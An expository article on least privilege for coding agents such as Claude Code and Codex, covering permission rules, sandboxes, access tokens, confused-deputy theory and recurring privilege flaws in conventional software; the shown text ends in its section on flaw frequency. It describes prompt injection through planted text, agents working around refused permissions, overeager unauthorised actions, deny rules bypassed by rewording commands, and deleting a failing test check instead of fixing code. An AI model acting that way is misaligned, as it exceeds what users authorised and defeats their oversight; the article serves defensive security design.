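# Least Privilege for AI Agents with Shell and File Access

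## How a coding agent gets its permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a program or user should have only the permissions its job requires. A permission, or privilege, is the right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as writing to a folder. Security engineers have applied the rule since the 1970s, mostly to software that a person operated and whose behaviour programmers had fixed in advance.

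A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands and edit files. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two examples. A developer can type "fix the failing tests" and leave the choice of commands to the model. This makes least privilege hard to apply, because nobody can list beforehand exactly which files and programs such a request will need. In practice, the agent often runs with access to nearly everything the developer's own account can reach.

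How far least privilege applies to agents that run commands and edit files depends on which privilege flaws recur in conventional software, whether agents' permissions have the same flaws, and how the permissions agents need differ from those of software that people operate themselves.

No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Theory provides definitions and reasons to expect trouble, but doesn't show how often it occurs. Vulnerability records, the public entries that each document one flaw under a CVE number, show what went wrong in a product and what the vendor changed, but they omit flaws nobody looked for. Incident reports describe real damage, but only in cases somebody chose to publish. Field measurements count the permissions people actually give to agents. Controlled tests can isolate a cause, but they use artificial tasks. Trials of enforcement measure how much a limit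 blocks and how much useful work it disrupts.

### Accounts, processes and file permissions

Operating systems such as Linux, macOS and Windows assign permissions to user accounts. Each person who logs in has an account, and so do many background services. A group is a named set of accounts, so an administrator can give "developers" access to a folder once instead of adding each person separately. Every file has an owner and a record of who may do what with it. In the traditional Unix scheme, that record has three entries (the owner, one group and everyone else), each of which allows or denies reading, writing and executing.

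On Unix-like systems, the root account is exempt from these checks. Anyone using it can change other people's files, create accounts and install software for the whole machine. On Windows, members of the Administrators group have nearly the same power.

The operating system runs each program as a process, and every process carries the identity of an account. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that identity against the file's permissions and either opens the file or returns an error. A process can start other processes, called its children. By default, the children run under the same account and receive a copy of the parent's environment variables, which are short named strings where developers often keep passwords and keys.

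On a traditional Unix system, this comparison involves only the account and the file, not the program, so a text editor and a game started by the same person can open the same documents. The usual name for this is ambient authority, meaning authority a program can use merely because of the account it runs under, without naming it for each action. Authority in general covers everything a program can bring about with the permissions and credentials it holds, directly or through other programs.

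People rarely work with administrator rights all day. On Unix-like systems, the `sudo` command runs a single program with those rights, and Windows asks for consent before starting a program with them. Without the person's approval, the process would lack the extra rights, and the kernel would refuse any action that required them.

### What the agent inherits

The model behind a coding agent usually runs in a vendor's data centre and has no direct access to the developer's machine. The harness is the local software that turns the model's output into commands and file edits and applies permission rules. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. A harness started from a terminal gets the same permissions as any other program the developer starts there. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the result: "If you can do it from the command line,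 Claude can too."

On a typical developer's machine, that includes the source code of other projects, private keys for logging in to servers, cloud credentials in configuration files and any internal network the machine can reach. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same inheritance for coding agents in general, and notes that it reverses the older design principle of denying access by default. Hegelich and colleagues are promoting their own security system, so their test results call for more caution than this description, which matches the vendor's.

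How much the inherited permissions matter depends partly on supervision. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding tools into six levels, from 0 to 5, by what a human still approves. At level 0, an autocomplete tool inserts nothing until the programmer accepts it. Tools first run commands at level 3, where the developer watches the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. From level 4, the developer reviews only the finished outcome, such as a pull request (a proposed set of changes to shared code), and a mistake can reach shared systems before anyone looks. The same product can be at level 2 when each change needs approval and at level 4 when it works unattended in the cloud.

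### The path of one command

Suppose a developer types "run the tests" in a JavaScript project. Claude Code makes a convenient example, because Anthropic documents its checks in detail.

The model can only request commands. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation, it replies with a structured block that names a command, and the application around it (the harness) runs that command in a shell and returns the output. Here the command is `npm test`, which runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists as its tests. The harness can inspect the full text before running it, but the text doesn't show what prompted the command. The model could request the same command because the developer asked for it or because of a sentence in a file it read. Developers can also give the model standing instructions, but these only affect what it attempts. Anthropic explains that the harness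 enforces the permission rules, and that no instruction to the model changes what the harness permits.

Next the harness compares the command with its stored rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user first, and an allow rule lets the action run without asking. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Rules can come from the organisation's administrators, the developer or the project, and no other setting can override the administrators' rules. A repository, meaning a folder of code under version control, can include its own allow rules, so a stranger's code can come with requests for permissions. In an interactive session, Claude Code doesn't apply a repository's allow rules until the user accepts a dialog that lists them.

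Permission rules are matched against the text of a command. Claude Code splits a chained command at its separators and requires every part to pass. The code editor Zed also splits chained commands for its own agent, according to Zed's *Tool permissions*. Claude Code also strips certain harmless prefixes, so a rule for `npm test` still applies when the command runs under a time limit. But with most programs, the same action can be written in many ways. A rule against `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server, misses a push with an extra option between the two words. Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

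If no rule decides whether an action is allowed and the session is in Manual mode, the user sees a permission prompt, which asks them to approve that one action before it runs. Anthropic's sample prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command itself, and a list of answers that includes "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *". The user can judge from this whether it makes sense to run the tests now, but the prompt doesn't show what the test script contains.

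When a developer chooses "Don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies in later sessions anywhere in the repository, and the star in the rule matches any further arguments. The rule restricts the text of the command but not the contents of the tests, which the agent often changes itself. In the steps that Anthropic lists for "fix the failing tests", for example, the model edits files and then runs the tests again. Claude Code also has a mode that accepts file edits without asking. In that mode, with the saved rule in place and no sandbox, code that the model has just written can run under the developer's account without anyone approving it. Permission to edit project files and permission to run a test command therefore combine to give the agent authority over almost everything the account can access.

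A permission prompt looks much like the consent dialog for administrator rights but protects less. The harness already has the user's authority before the prompt appears, and the prompt is a check inside the harness's own code. If that code has a flaw or misses a case, the operating system won't block the command, because the user's account is allowed to run it.

Often no human answers at this step. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that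 users accept 93% of manual prompts. A classifier may catch a dangerous command that no rule names, but because it reviews the command before it runs, it can misjudge what a script will do. Another mode skips permission prompts altogether, and Anthropic advises users to keep it for isolated environments such as virtual machines.

After approval, the harness starts the command, and the kernel checks every attempt to open a file against the permissions of the developer's account. These checks will normally stop the test script from altering system files or another user's documents, but they won't stop it from reading the developer's private keys, because the developer is allowed to read them and account permissions don't vary by task.

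A sandbox sets narrower limits than the account's own permissions. The operating system applies them to a process and its children, restricting what those processes can read, write or reach over the network. Anthropic notes that the limits hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on with the standard settings, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, and a connection to a new internet domain needs approval. Commands can still read most of the computer, including credential files, unless the user lists what to protect. OpenAI's Codex has stricter defaults on a developer's machine. The sandbox is on, commands have no network access, and they can write only to the active workspace. A separate policy determines when Codex must ask before going beyond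 these limits.

A user could easily miss how the sandbox and the stored rules affect each other. With the sandbox on, Claude Code by default runs most sandboxed commands without a prompt. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to rerun it outside, and a matching allow rule also approves that retry. So a developer who once chose "don't ask again" for `npm test` has also agreed to run it unsandboxed, unless a setting turns such retries off.

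`npm test` starts a test runner, which loads the project's code and the third-party packages it depends on, and these may start a database, a browser or more shells. By default, all of them run under the developer's account with the developer's environment variables. The harness does not approve or deny any of these later steps. A developer can write a rule that denies the agent access to a file of passwords, and the agent's own file-reading tools will follow it, but Anthropic states that the rule does not apply to a script that opens the file itself. To block such a script, the developer needs the sandbox or some other limit on the running process.

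### MCP servers, access tokens and prompt injection

Many agents also act on systems beyond the developer's machine. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface released in November 2024. Typical tools search a bug tracker or query a database. The harness starts a local server as another process, which in Claude Code runs outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Permission rules can name a server or one of its tools, but in Claude Code's settings files they can't restrict a tool's arguments, so a rule can allow database queries but can't limit them to one table.

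Remote services don't recognise local accounts, so they attach permissions to an access token, a secret string that stands in for a password. Anyone who has the token can generally use it, so any process that can read the developer's environment variables or configuration files may have the token's permissions too. A token created for convenience may cover every repository the developer can change. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a narrower arrangement, in which the program that uploads code has only a limited credential of its own. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the request, for instance that it goes to the configured branch, and then attaches the real token before passing the request to the code-hosting service GitHub.

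Everything the agent reads reaches the model as text, whether it is test output, a web page or a bug report fetched by an MCP server. Prompt injection is text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, quoted by Hegelich and colleagues, traces the problem to the blurred line between data and instructions in applications built on language models, so someone without access to the developer's machine can try to direct the agent by planting a sentence where it is likely to read it. If the model follows that sentence, the resulting command is run in the same way as `npm test` and under the same account. An agent can also exceed its task without an attacker by taking an overeager action, which is a step meant to help with the task that the user did not authorise. In both cases, the kernel treats the agent's actions as the developer's own.

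## Theory: what least privilege requires and why agents make it harder

Most of the relevant theory comes from work on programs that ran with their users' full authority long before coding agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. Least privilege is one of them, and in practice it depends on two others, fail-safe defaults and complete mediation.

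Saltzer and Schroeder intended least privilege mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also expected it to make audits easier, because when someone misuses a permission, investigators only have to examine the programs that hold it.

Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a needed permission, a program stops working and somebody complains. Forgetting to forbid a dangerous action breaks nothing, so the gap can go unnoticed for years. A deny rule that misses a variant of `git push` leaves this kind of gap.

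Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object and can reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since that result may no longer be right. A "don't ask again" rule is such a remembered result. If the rule lets an agent run the tests, it still applies after the agent has rewritten them.

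### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still allow one it should have refused. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also contained the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found that it covered the directory, and allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

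A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into misusing authority that another party gave it. Tymshare's compiler held authority from both the company and whoever ran the program, and it could not indicate which one it was using for a given write. Hardy considered having the compiler check file names, but users had good reasons to send output to other directories, sometimes even the compiler's own, and a list of forbidden files would need updating whenever someone added a file. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and some of the permissions they used had nothing to do with files.

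*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. A sentence planted in a bug report plays the same role as the name of the billing file. The agent is harder to fix than the compiler, because a programmer could trace which file name in the compiler came from the user and which was built in, while a model has no dependable record of who wrote which part of its input.

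### Ambient authority and capabilities

Hardy's compiler relied on ambient authority. It gave the operating system a file name without specifying which permission to use. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) points out that Unix programs open files the same way.

The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has one capability for the statistics file, and the user supplies another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, so the trick fails even if nothing checks file names. Hardy also claimed that capability systems were usually smaller than conventional ones. That claim rests on the experience of his employer, Key Logic, which built its own capability-based operating system, but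 his argument about the compiler doesn't depend on it.

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`, which could do its work with no other access. The result is the same, but `cp` needs far broader permission because it looks up the names itself, whereas in the second command the shell does this on the user's behalf.

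A coding agent needs even more access than `cp`, because a developer who types "fix the failing tests" names no files and the model chooses them. Capabilities work well when a user can choose a resource and grant access to it in a single act, such as picking a document in a dialog box. A request in ordinary prose rarely includes such an act, so someone or something has to work out afterwards which resources the developer meant.

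Even when someone knows what access an agent needs, account permissions can't express it. Systems that attach a list of permitted accounts to each file work best when administrators can list the accounts in advance. They can do this for people, but processes appear and disappear too quickly. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue that least privilege requires a separate set of permissions for each running program and controls on individual resources, such as a single new file. Ordinary Unix accounts don't meet the first requirement, so the kernel treats the agent and the developer alike. A sandbox provides part of what these accounts lack.

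The same literature distinguishes permission from authority. Suppose Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does and sends him copies of the text. Bob then has the authority to learn the file's contents. Miller and Shapiro point out that the 1975 principle leaves open whether a program should have the fewest permissions or the least authority. Saltzer and Schroeder had already come close to this distinction when they wrote that finding out whether a user could ever read a file requires checking whether the user has access now, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. An agent that can't read a file but can edit the rule that blocks it has the authority to read it.

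### Measuring sufficiency and excess

Let N(t) be the set of permissions that task t needs, and let G, the grant, be the set the agent holds while working on it. The grant is sufficient if it includes every permission the task needs, or N(t) ⊆ G. The excess is G \ N(t), the permissions in G that the task doesn't need. Least privilege requires a sufficient grant with no excess, so G = N(t).

Three common requests are fixing a test, updating a dependency (a third-party package the project uses) and applying a database migration (a scripted change to a database's structure). All three need permission to read the project's files, and each also needs three permissions that the other two don't.

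| Task | Permissions that only this task needs |
|---|---|
| Fix a test | Edit source and test files; run the test command; write to the test-output folder |
| Update a dependency | Edit the list of dependencies; connect to the package registry; write to the folder of installed packages |
| Apply a database migration | Read the database password; connect to the database server; change the structure of its tables |

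A developer who wants the agent to handle all three tasks without interruption has to grant the union of their permissions, which is 1 + (3 × 3) = 10. Each task uses four, so six are idle during any task. While fixing a test, for instance, the agent can also read the database password. Leaving out the three database permissions reduces the grant to seven, with three idle during a test fix, but then the agent can't do the migration. Only a separate grant for each task removes the excess without blocking any work.

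A per-task grant relies on an estimate of N(t), and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that such estimates can be too narrow or too broad. An estimate can also be both at once. For example, an estimate for the dependency update might omit the connection to the package registry, which the task needs, and include editing source files, which it doesn't. The number of permissions would still be right, so counting them would not reveal either error.

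The count also treats all permissions as equally dangerous. Suppose each database permission counts as three and every other permission as one. Under the grant of ten, six permissions are idle during both a test fix and the migration. The weighted excess is 12 during the test fix, when three of the idle permissions are database permissions, but only 6 during the migration, when none are. The definitions don't supply these weights, which depend on a judgement about harm.

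Real tasks are less tidy than these examples. A dependency update usually ends with a test run, which adds permissions to N(t) and reduces the excess. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro observed in *The Structure of Authority* (2005) that a program's needs change as it runs, and the same is true of an agent's needs during a task. The migration needs the password when it connects to the database, but not while the agent is reading the project's files. A grant that exactly matches the needs of the whole task can therefore be excessive for most of the task.

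The most important limitation of G is that it counts permissions, not authority. An agent that fixes the test with exactly the four permissions in the example has no excess permissions, but the tests it edits and runs can still open the password file if they aren't sandboxed.

### How agents differ from software that people operate

Much of the argument that agents are a new problem rests on four claims: the person granting permission doesn't know the task yet, no developer writes the policy, data can act as instructions, and an agent that is refused permission tries another way. Some of these also hold for a person typing commands at a shell, or for a script interpreter such as Python, which runs code it reads from a file.

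*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app generally has one purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions and show them to the user at installation. The permissions an agent needs become clear only when the user states a task. In the paper's example, an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service, needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box.

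This difficulty predates agents. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro argued that nobody can determine how much authority a program needs until someone makes a request, so programs get enough authority for anything a user might ask. The same is true of a shell, a script interpreter, and an administrator who logs in to investigate a fault without knowing which files will matter. Agents do differ from Android apps in this respect, but Android apps are an unusually easy case.

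Agents make it harder to change access safely once work has begun. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for a scope that adjusts as the task evolves. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) explains that a policy written at the start can't realistically list every log, network address and diagnostic command the agent may need. It also explains that if the policy changes in response to what the agent finds, untrusted data can influence the change. A person who asks for more access midway can also be misled, but with an agent, the text that prompts the request may come from an attacker, and another model reading the same text may judge the request.

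Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Companies give employees permissions by role because setting them separately for each task was never practical. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and grant only the permissions it requires. Noyan tested this with 600 task descriptions for an invented company and fifteen possible permissions, using 500 to train a classifier and 100 to test it. Compared with granting every permission, limits by department cut risk-weighted permissions by 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

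At the recommended settings, though, the classifier withheld at least one needed permission from 21% of the test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for practical use. The removal figure also counts permissions withheld by mistake. Every description in the dataset came with a known list of required permissions, unlike a request such as "find out why the server is slow". The experiment supports per-task grants for short, well-defined office tasks, but doesn't test them on open-ended programming.

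Developers write some of an agent's policy when they choose the harness's default rules, and administrators can add their own. But none of them knows both the task and the steps it will take. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent has no fixed program for an engineer to analyse, because the model in effect writes new programs as it works. Nobody writes a policy fitted to each task and its steps for a person at a shell either, and an organisation relies instead on that person's role, training and judgement. A script interpreter also lacks a policy suited to each script, but someone can review the script's text before it runs.

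The third claim, that data can act as instructions, distinguishes agents from ordinary programs more clearly. Ordinary programs sometimes treat input as code by mistake, but a script interpreter has fixed rules for which text is code, so a programmer can find and fix the mistake. In an agent, data is often supposed to act as instructions. An agent couldn't learn to use a tool if the tool's documentation didn't influence what the model does. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes more code. Web browsers do this constantly, and they limit the danger by identifying the site that supplied each script and restricting what the script can access. Agents have no equally reliable way to identify the source of an instruction or to confine its effect inside the model.

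People also act on what they read, and a message that persuades an administrator to run a harmful command works much like a prompt injection. Because agents share this weakness, a control designed for scripts, in which a reviewer approves the code and then ignores the data, won't work for them.

The fourth claim is that an agent, when blocked, looks for another way to finish. A script normally stops with an error unless its author wrote a fallback. People often look for other routes too, and in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder already considered it a major complication that the intruder might be an otherwise legitimate user. Surapani and colleagues describe agents as processing the result of each action and revising the next, which is useful when a command fails for a harmless reason. Only experiments can establish how often models work around a refusal.

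If they do so at all, refusing one permission has little value when a combination of the others leads to the same result, and imperfect checks become weaker because the agent can try again. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each of a hundred attempts had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows why an approval classifier can't replace a limit that the operating system enforces every time.

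Three of the four properties also apply to people using a shell, and the fourth, confusing data with instructions, has precedents in both people and software. Agents are unusual among programs because they combine all four. The model chooses actions almost as freely as a person would, any file it reads may change that choice, and the resulting command runs with the developer's authority.

### The levels at which privilege can be narrowed

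Developers and administrators can narrow an agent's permissions at the level of the tool, the call, the argument, the data or the delegation. The database migration shows what each level contributes.

At the tool level, least privilege means deciding whether the agent has a database tool at all. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the set of tools visible to the model as its standing authority. This approach makes sense when each tool does one thing, but it is less useful for a coding agent, because a shell is a single tool that can start almost any program on the machine, including a database client.

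A restriction on calls applies to each use of a tool separately. For example, the agent could use the database tool during the migration and then lose access to it. Surapani and colleagues favour deciding access at each call, because holding a credential doesn't show that an action is part of the task the user delegated.

Restrictions on arguments limit what the agent can pass to a tool. A rule might allow a migration on the test database and refuse the same command on the live one. This only helps when the arguments determine the command's effect. A database name usually does, but the effect of `npm test` depends mostly on what is in the test script.

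Data restrictions control where information can go after the agent has read it. The migration needs the password and a network connection, but it only needs to send the password to the database server. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the same need with a person who gives income details to a tax adviser but doesn't want a firm that compiles mailing lists to get them. They reported that systems with such controls were rare and incomplete. Language models make these restrictions harder to enforce because anything a model has read can influence anything it writes.

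Delegation restrictions limit what the agent passes to other programs and agents. If it starts a second agent to document the migration, that agent needs the project's files but not the database password. But an ordinary child process may inherit the password through its environment variables. According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-designed delegation chain can only shrink as it passes from one participant to the next.

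*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege is insufficient even when each agent's own permissions are correct. An agent may be able to approve access it doesn't have itself, or write a file that a more powerful agent reads and acts on. Parisel therefore proposes analysing which agents can influence which others. This analysis identifies possible influence but doesn't measure how often it leads to harm. Parisel's objection is stronger against least permission than against least authority, because authority by definition includes what a program can cause through others.

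All five levels raise the practical problem of where to put the check. The harness has the text of a command but not its later effects, while the kernel handles each file access without information about the task. For browser agents, Christodorescu and colleagues note that rules about individual clicks make little sense, but the web request a click produces shows what the agent is about to change. Coding agents have no single point with a comparable view of everything they do.

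### Misuse of a permission the task needs

Least privilege can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission that its task requires. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro write that least authority, by definition, includes enough authority to get the job done. In the migration example, an agent with no excess permissions can still delete a column that the application uses, along with its data, because the task requires permission to change the structure of tables.

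Narrower permissions reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a rule lets an agent change only the table it needs to change, the agent can't misuse its write access to damage other tables, but it can still damage that one. A rule that blocked every wrong change would have to specify the correct change exactly, and writing that rule would mean doing most of the task.

An agent can make a failing test pass by correcting the program or by deleting the check that fails. If the project keeps its source code and tests in the same folder, permission to edit that folder allows both. Making the test file read-only would stop the agent from deleting the check, but it would also stop the agent from repairing a test that is wrong. Someone has to review the change to tell whether it repairs the test or removes a valid check.

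## Vulnerability records: the privilege flaws that recur in conventional software

Five classes of privilege flaw recur in vulnerability records for conventional software. An admin-equivalent permission looks limited but lets its holder gain full control. Writable configuration means that a privileged program takes its settings from a file that an ordinary user can change. Missing authorisation checks let people use administrative functions they shouldn't have access to. A misleading path is a file name that passes a check but turns out to refer to a different file. Standing excess authority consists of permissions and credentials that an account keeps but doesn't need for its work.

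Admin-equivalent permissions and standing excess authority are mistakes in what an administrator granted. In the other three classes, the grants may be correct, but a program trusts something supplied by a user who has less authority than it does. Tymshare's compiler had this flaw, since it accepted the name of the billing file from a user.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws into more than 900 types so that analysts can count how often programmers make each kind of mistake. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains the catalogue.

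### Admin-equivalent permissions

Docker runs software in containers, which are isolated environments on one machine. Its background service normally runs as root and accepts commands from any member of the `docker` group. An administrator may add a developer to the group just so that they can start containers, but membership gives the developer much the same power as the root password, because members can also use the service to act on the rest of the machine.

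Many organisations have a similar problem with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts and computers on a company network. Those accounts and computers form a domain, and a domain administrator controls all of them. A joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (NSA and CISA, 2023) described how ordinary users could gain that control through certificates, which are digital credentials that a user or computer can present instead of a password. Active Directory issues certificates from templates, which determine who can request one and what it contains.

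The agencies' assessment teams found certificate templates with two settings that are dangerous together. One let ordinary users request a certificate, and the other let the requester choose the name on it. The server failed to check that the name belonged to the requester, so an ordinary user could obtain a certificate in the name of a privileged account. Neither setting is specific to administrators, so someone reviewing the list of administrator accounts would not notice the problem.

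The same advisory warns against letting ordinary users edit a template's permissions. Users who can edit them can give themselves any access to the template that they lack. Saltzer and Schroeder described this indirect route in 1975.

NSA and CISA don't assign a CWE type to these cases. The closest types are CWE-266, incorrect privilege assignment, and CWE-732, incorrect permission assignment for a critical resource. Administrators usually have to fix such flaws by changing settings, because the software is working as configured. They can limit who may request certificates from a template, or require an authorised signature on each request. They can also run the Docker service without root, or reserve the docker group for people who already have administrator rights.

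### Writable configuration

Programs that run as root often read their settings from files. If an ordinary user can change such a file or choose which file the program reads, that user can influence what the program does as root.

CVE-2025-32463, a flaw in `sudo`, is a recent example. Mirch (2025), in *Vulnerability advisory*, notes that organisations commonly use `sudo` to implement least privilege because it lets administrators delegate particular tasks. Its `--chroot` option runs a command with a chosen folder as the top of the command's file system. According to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), affected versions run with this option used a settings file, `nsswitch.conf`, from a folder that the user controlled. This file governs how programs look up the names of users and machines. `sudo` should have accepted it only from the system's settings folder, which ordinary users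 can't change. Because `sudo` trusted the user's copy, the user could obtain root access.

Mirch found that any local user could do this, even if the administrator had written no `sudo` rules for that user. Careful rules gave no protection because the flaw was in `sudo` itself, which enforces them.

The official record lists versions from 1.9.14 up to, but not including, 1.9.17p1 as affected, so a change in 1.9.14 probably introduced the flaw. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025) supports this by listing Ubuntu 22.04 and several older releases as unaffected. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry, *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), classifies the flaw as CWE-829, in which a program includes functionality from an untrusted source.

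`sudo`'s developers fixed the flaw in version 1.9.17p1. The usual fix for this class of flaw is to make the privileged program read settings only from places that ordinary users can't write to. The program can also give up its extra rights before it reads anything a user supplied. Developers of a coding agent's harness face a similar choice about whether to trust allow rules contained in a repository.

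### Missing authorisation checks

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that person may do what they ask. A program can identify a customer correctly but fail to check their permissions, and so let them use a function meant for administrators.

*Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a flaw in Mall4cloud, an application with about 6,000 stars on GitHub. Mall4cloud consists of microservices, small programs that pass requests to one another. In the paper's simplified example, a user, Alice, asks to change her role to developer. One service confirms her identity, another prepares the change, and a third carries it out. The third service checks that Alice may change roles but doesn't check which role she has requested, so she could request the administrator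 role and receive it.

Dividing an application into services makes this mistake easier to make. No single service handles the whole request, so the programmers of each one have to decide which checks to perform and which to leave to the others. If they all assume that another service checks Alice's eligibility, the application never checks it.

The check in the example covers too little, so the closest type is CWE-863, incorrect authorisation. CWE-862, missing authorisation, applies when a program has no such check. CWE-306, missing authentication, covers critical functions that people can use without logging in.

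The usual fix is to put the check in the service that carries out the action. The service should check the user, the action and the particular object (here, the requested role) against its rules, and refuse anything no rule allows. This amounts to complete mediation with fail-safe defaults.

### Misleading paths

A program can check a path such as `/home/alice/notes.txt`, approve it and still open the wrong file if part of the path redirects to another location.

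One cause is the symbolic link, a small file that redirects anyone who opens it to another file. Suppose a backup program runs as root and writes its log in a folder that other users can change. If one of them replaces the log with a link, the program may overwrite whatever file the link points to. A path can also contain steps up to a parent folder, so it can begin inside a permitted folder and end outside it. And if a program checks a file before opening it, another process may swap the file between the two steps.

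NSA and CISA include a case of this kind, CVE-2022-30333, among the flaws their teams had seen attackers exploit. The flaw was in UnRAR, a program that the Zimbra email system used to unpack archives in incoming mail, and the attackers exploited it on an unpatched Zimbra installation. UnRAR took the names of the files to create from the archive itself. It should have kept every file inside the folder chosen for unpacking, but on Linux and Unix, versions before 6.12 could write files elsewhere. Anyone who could email the server could supply an archive that exploited this.

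The CWE catalogue lists these flaws under several types. CWE-22, path traversal, covers paths that lead outside a permitted folder, and CWE-59, link following, covers links to an unintended file.

Programmers usually fix path-checking flaws by resolving the path to its real location before checking it. The program then has to keep using the file it opened, because the name could point to a different file if it looked it up again. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` has a similar protection, since the shell opens both files and `cat` never looks up their names. Running a program under an account with few permissions doesn't correct a faulty check, but it limits which files a mistake can damage.

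### Standing excess authority

Accounts tend to gain permissions over time, which NSA and CISA call privilege creep. As organisations grow and staff change jobs, administrators grant new access and often leave the old access in place. Privilege creep is hard to see in Active Directory because an account can receive permissions through several layers of nested groups.

Software accounts also accumulate permissions they don't need. Many applications run under a service account, which is created for a program instead of a person, and administrators often give these accounts broad permissions across the domain. Someone who takes over the application gets all of those permissions. NSA and CISA also describe printers and scanners that store the password of a privileged domain account so that users can send scans to a shared drive. Saving a scan requires permission to write to one folder, but these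 accounts could do far more, and the devices often still had the manufacturer's default password.

In one assessment described in an NSA and CISA advisory, a team sent a user a deceptive message and persuaded them to download and run a malicious file. The user's account had administrative permissions, and the team took over the whole domain in less than a business day. NSA and CISA attribute the speed of the takeover to those permissions. The advisory doesn't describe a matching attempt against an ordinary account in the same network, so it's unclear how much longer the attack would have taken without them.

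Forgotten credentials have a similar effect. The agencies' teams regularly found unencrypted passwords on shared drives, including some that belonged to domain administrators. Anyone who could read a drive containing an administrator's password effectively had administrator access.

The closest weakness types are CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, and CWE-269, improper privilege management. CWE-798 covers passwords and keys that programmers write into the software, which are one source of lasting credentials. The usual remedy is to remove permissions nobody uses, give administrators a separate account for everyday work, and replace permanent credentials with ones that expire. These steps must be repeated regularly because excess privileges build up again as people and tasks change.

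### How often the flaws occur

Four public lists give some idea of how common these flaws are. MITRE ranks types of weakness by the CVE records they produce, and CISA lists individual flaws that attackers have used. OWASP (a software security non-profit) ranks risks in web applications, and the 2023 advisory lists the most common mistakes in network settings.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) is the latest edition of the first list. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) explains that it uses 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. Each type gets a frequency score F, which is 0 for the rarest type and 1 for the commonest. It also gets a severity score S on the same scale, based on the average severity of its flaws. MITRE then calculates the type's overall score as

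F × S × 100.

A type halfway up both scales scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25. A type that has the highest average severity but is a hundredth of the way up the frequency scale scores 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1. Rare flaws therefore rank low even if each one gives an attacker complete control.

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) when the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy such as an update. Frequency is not a criterion. The `sudo` flaw became public on 30 June 2025 and entered KEV on 29 September, according to CVELogic's *CVE-2025-32463* (2025), a commercial copy of the data.

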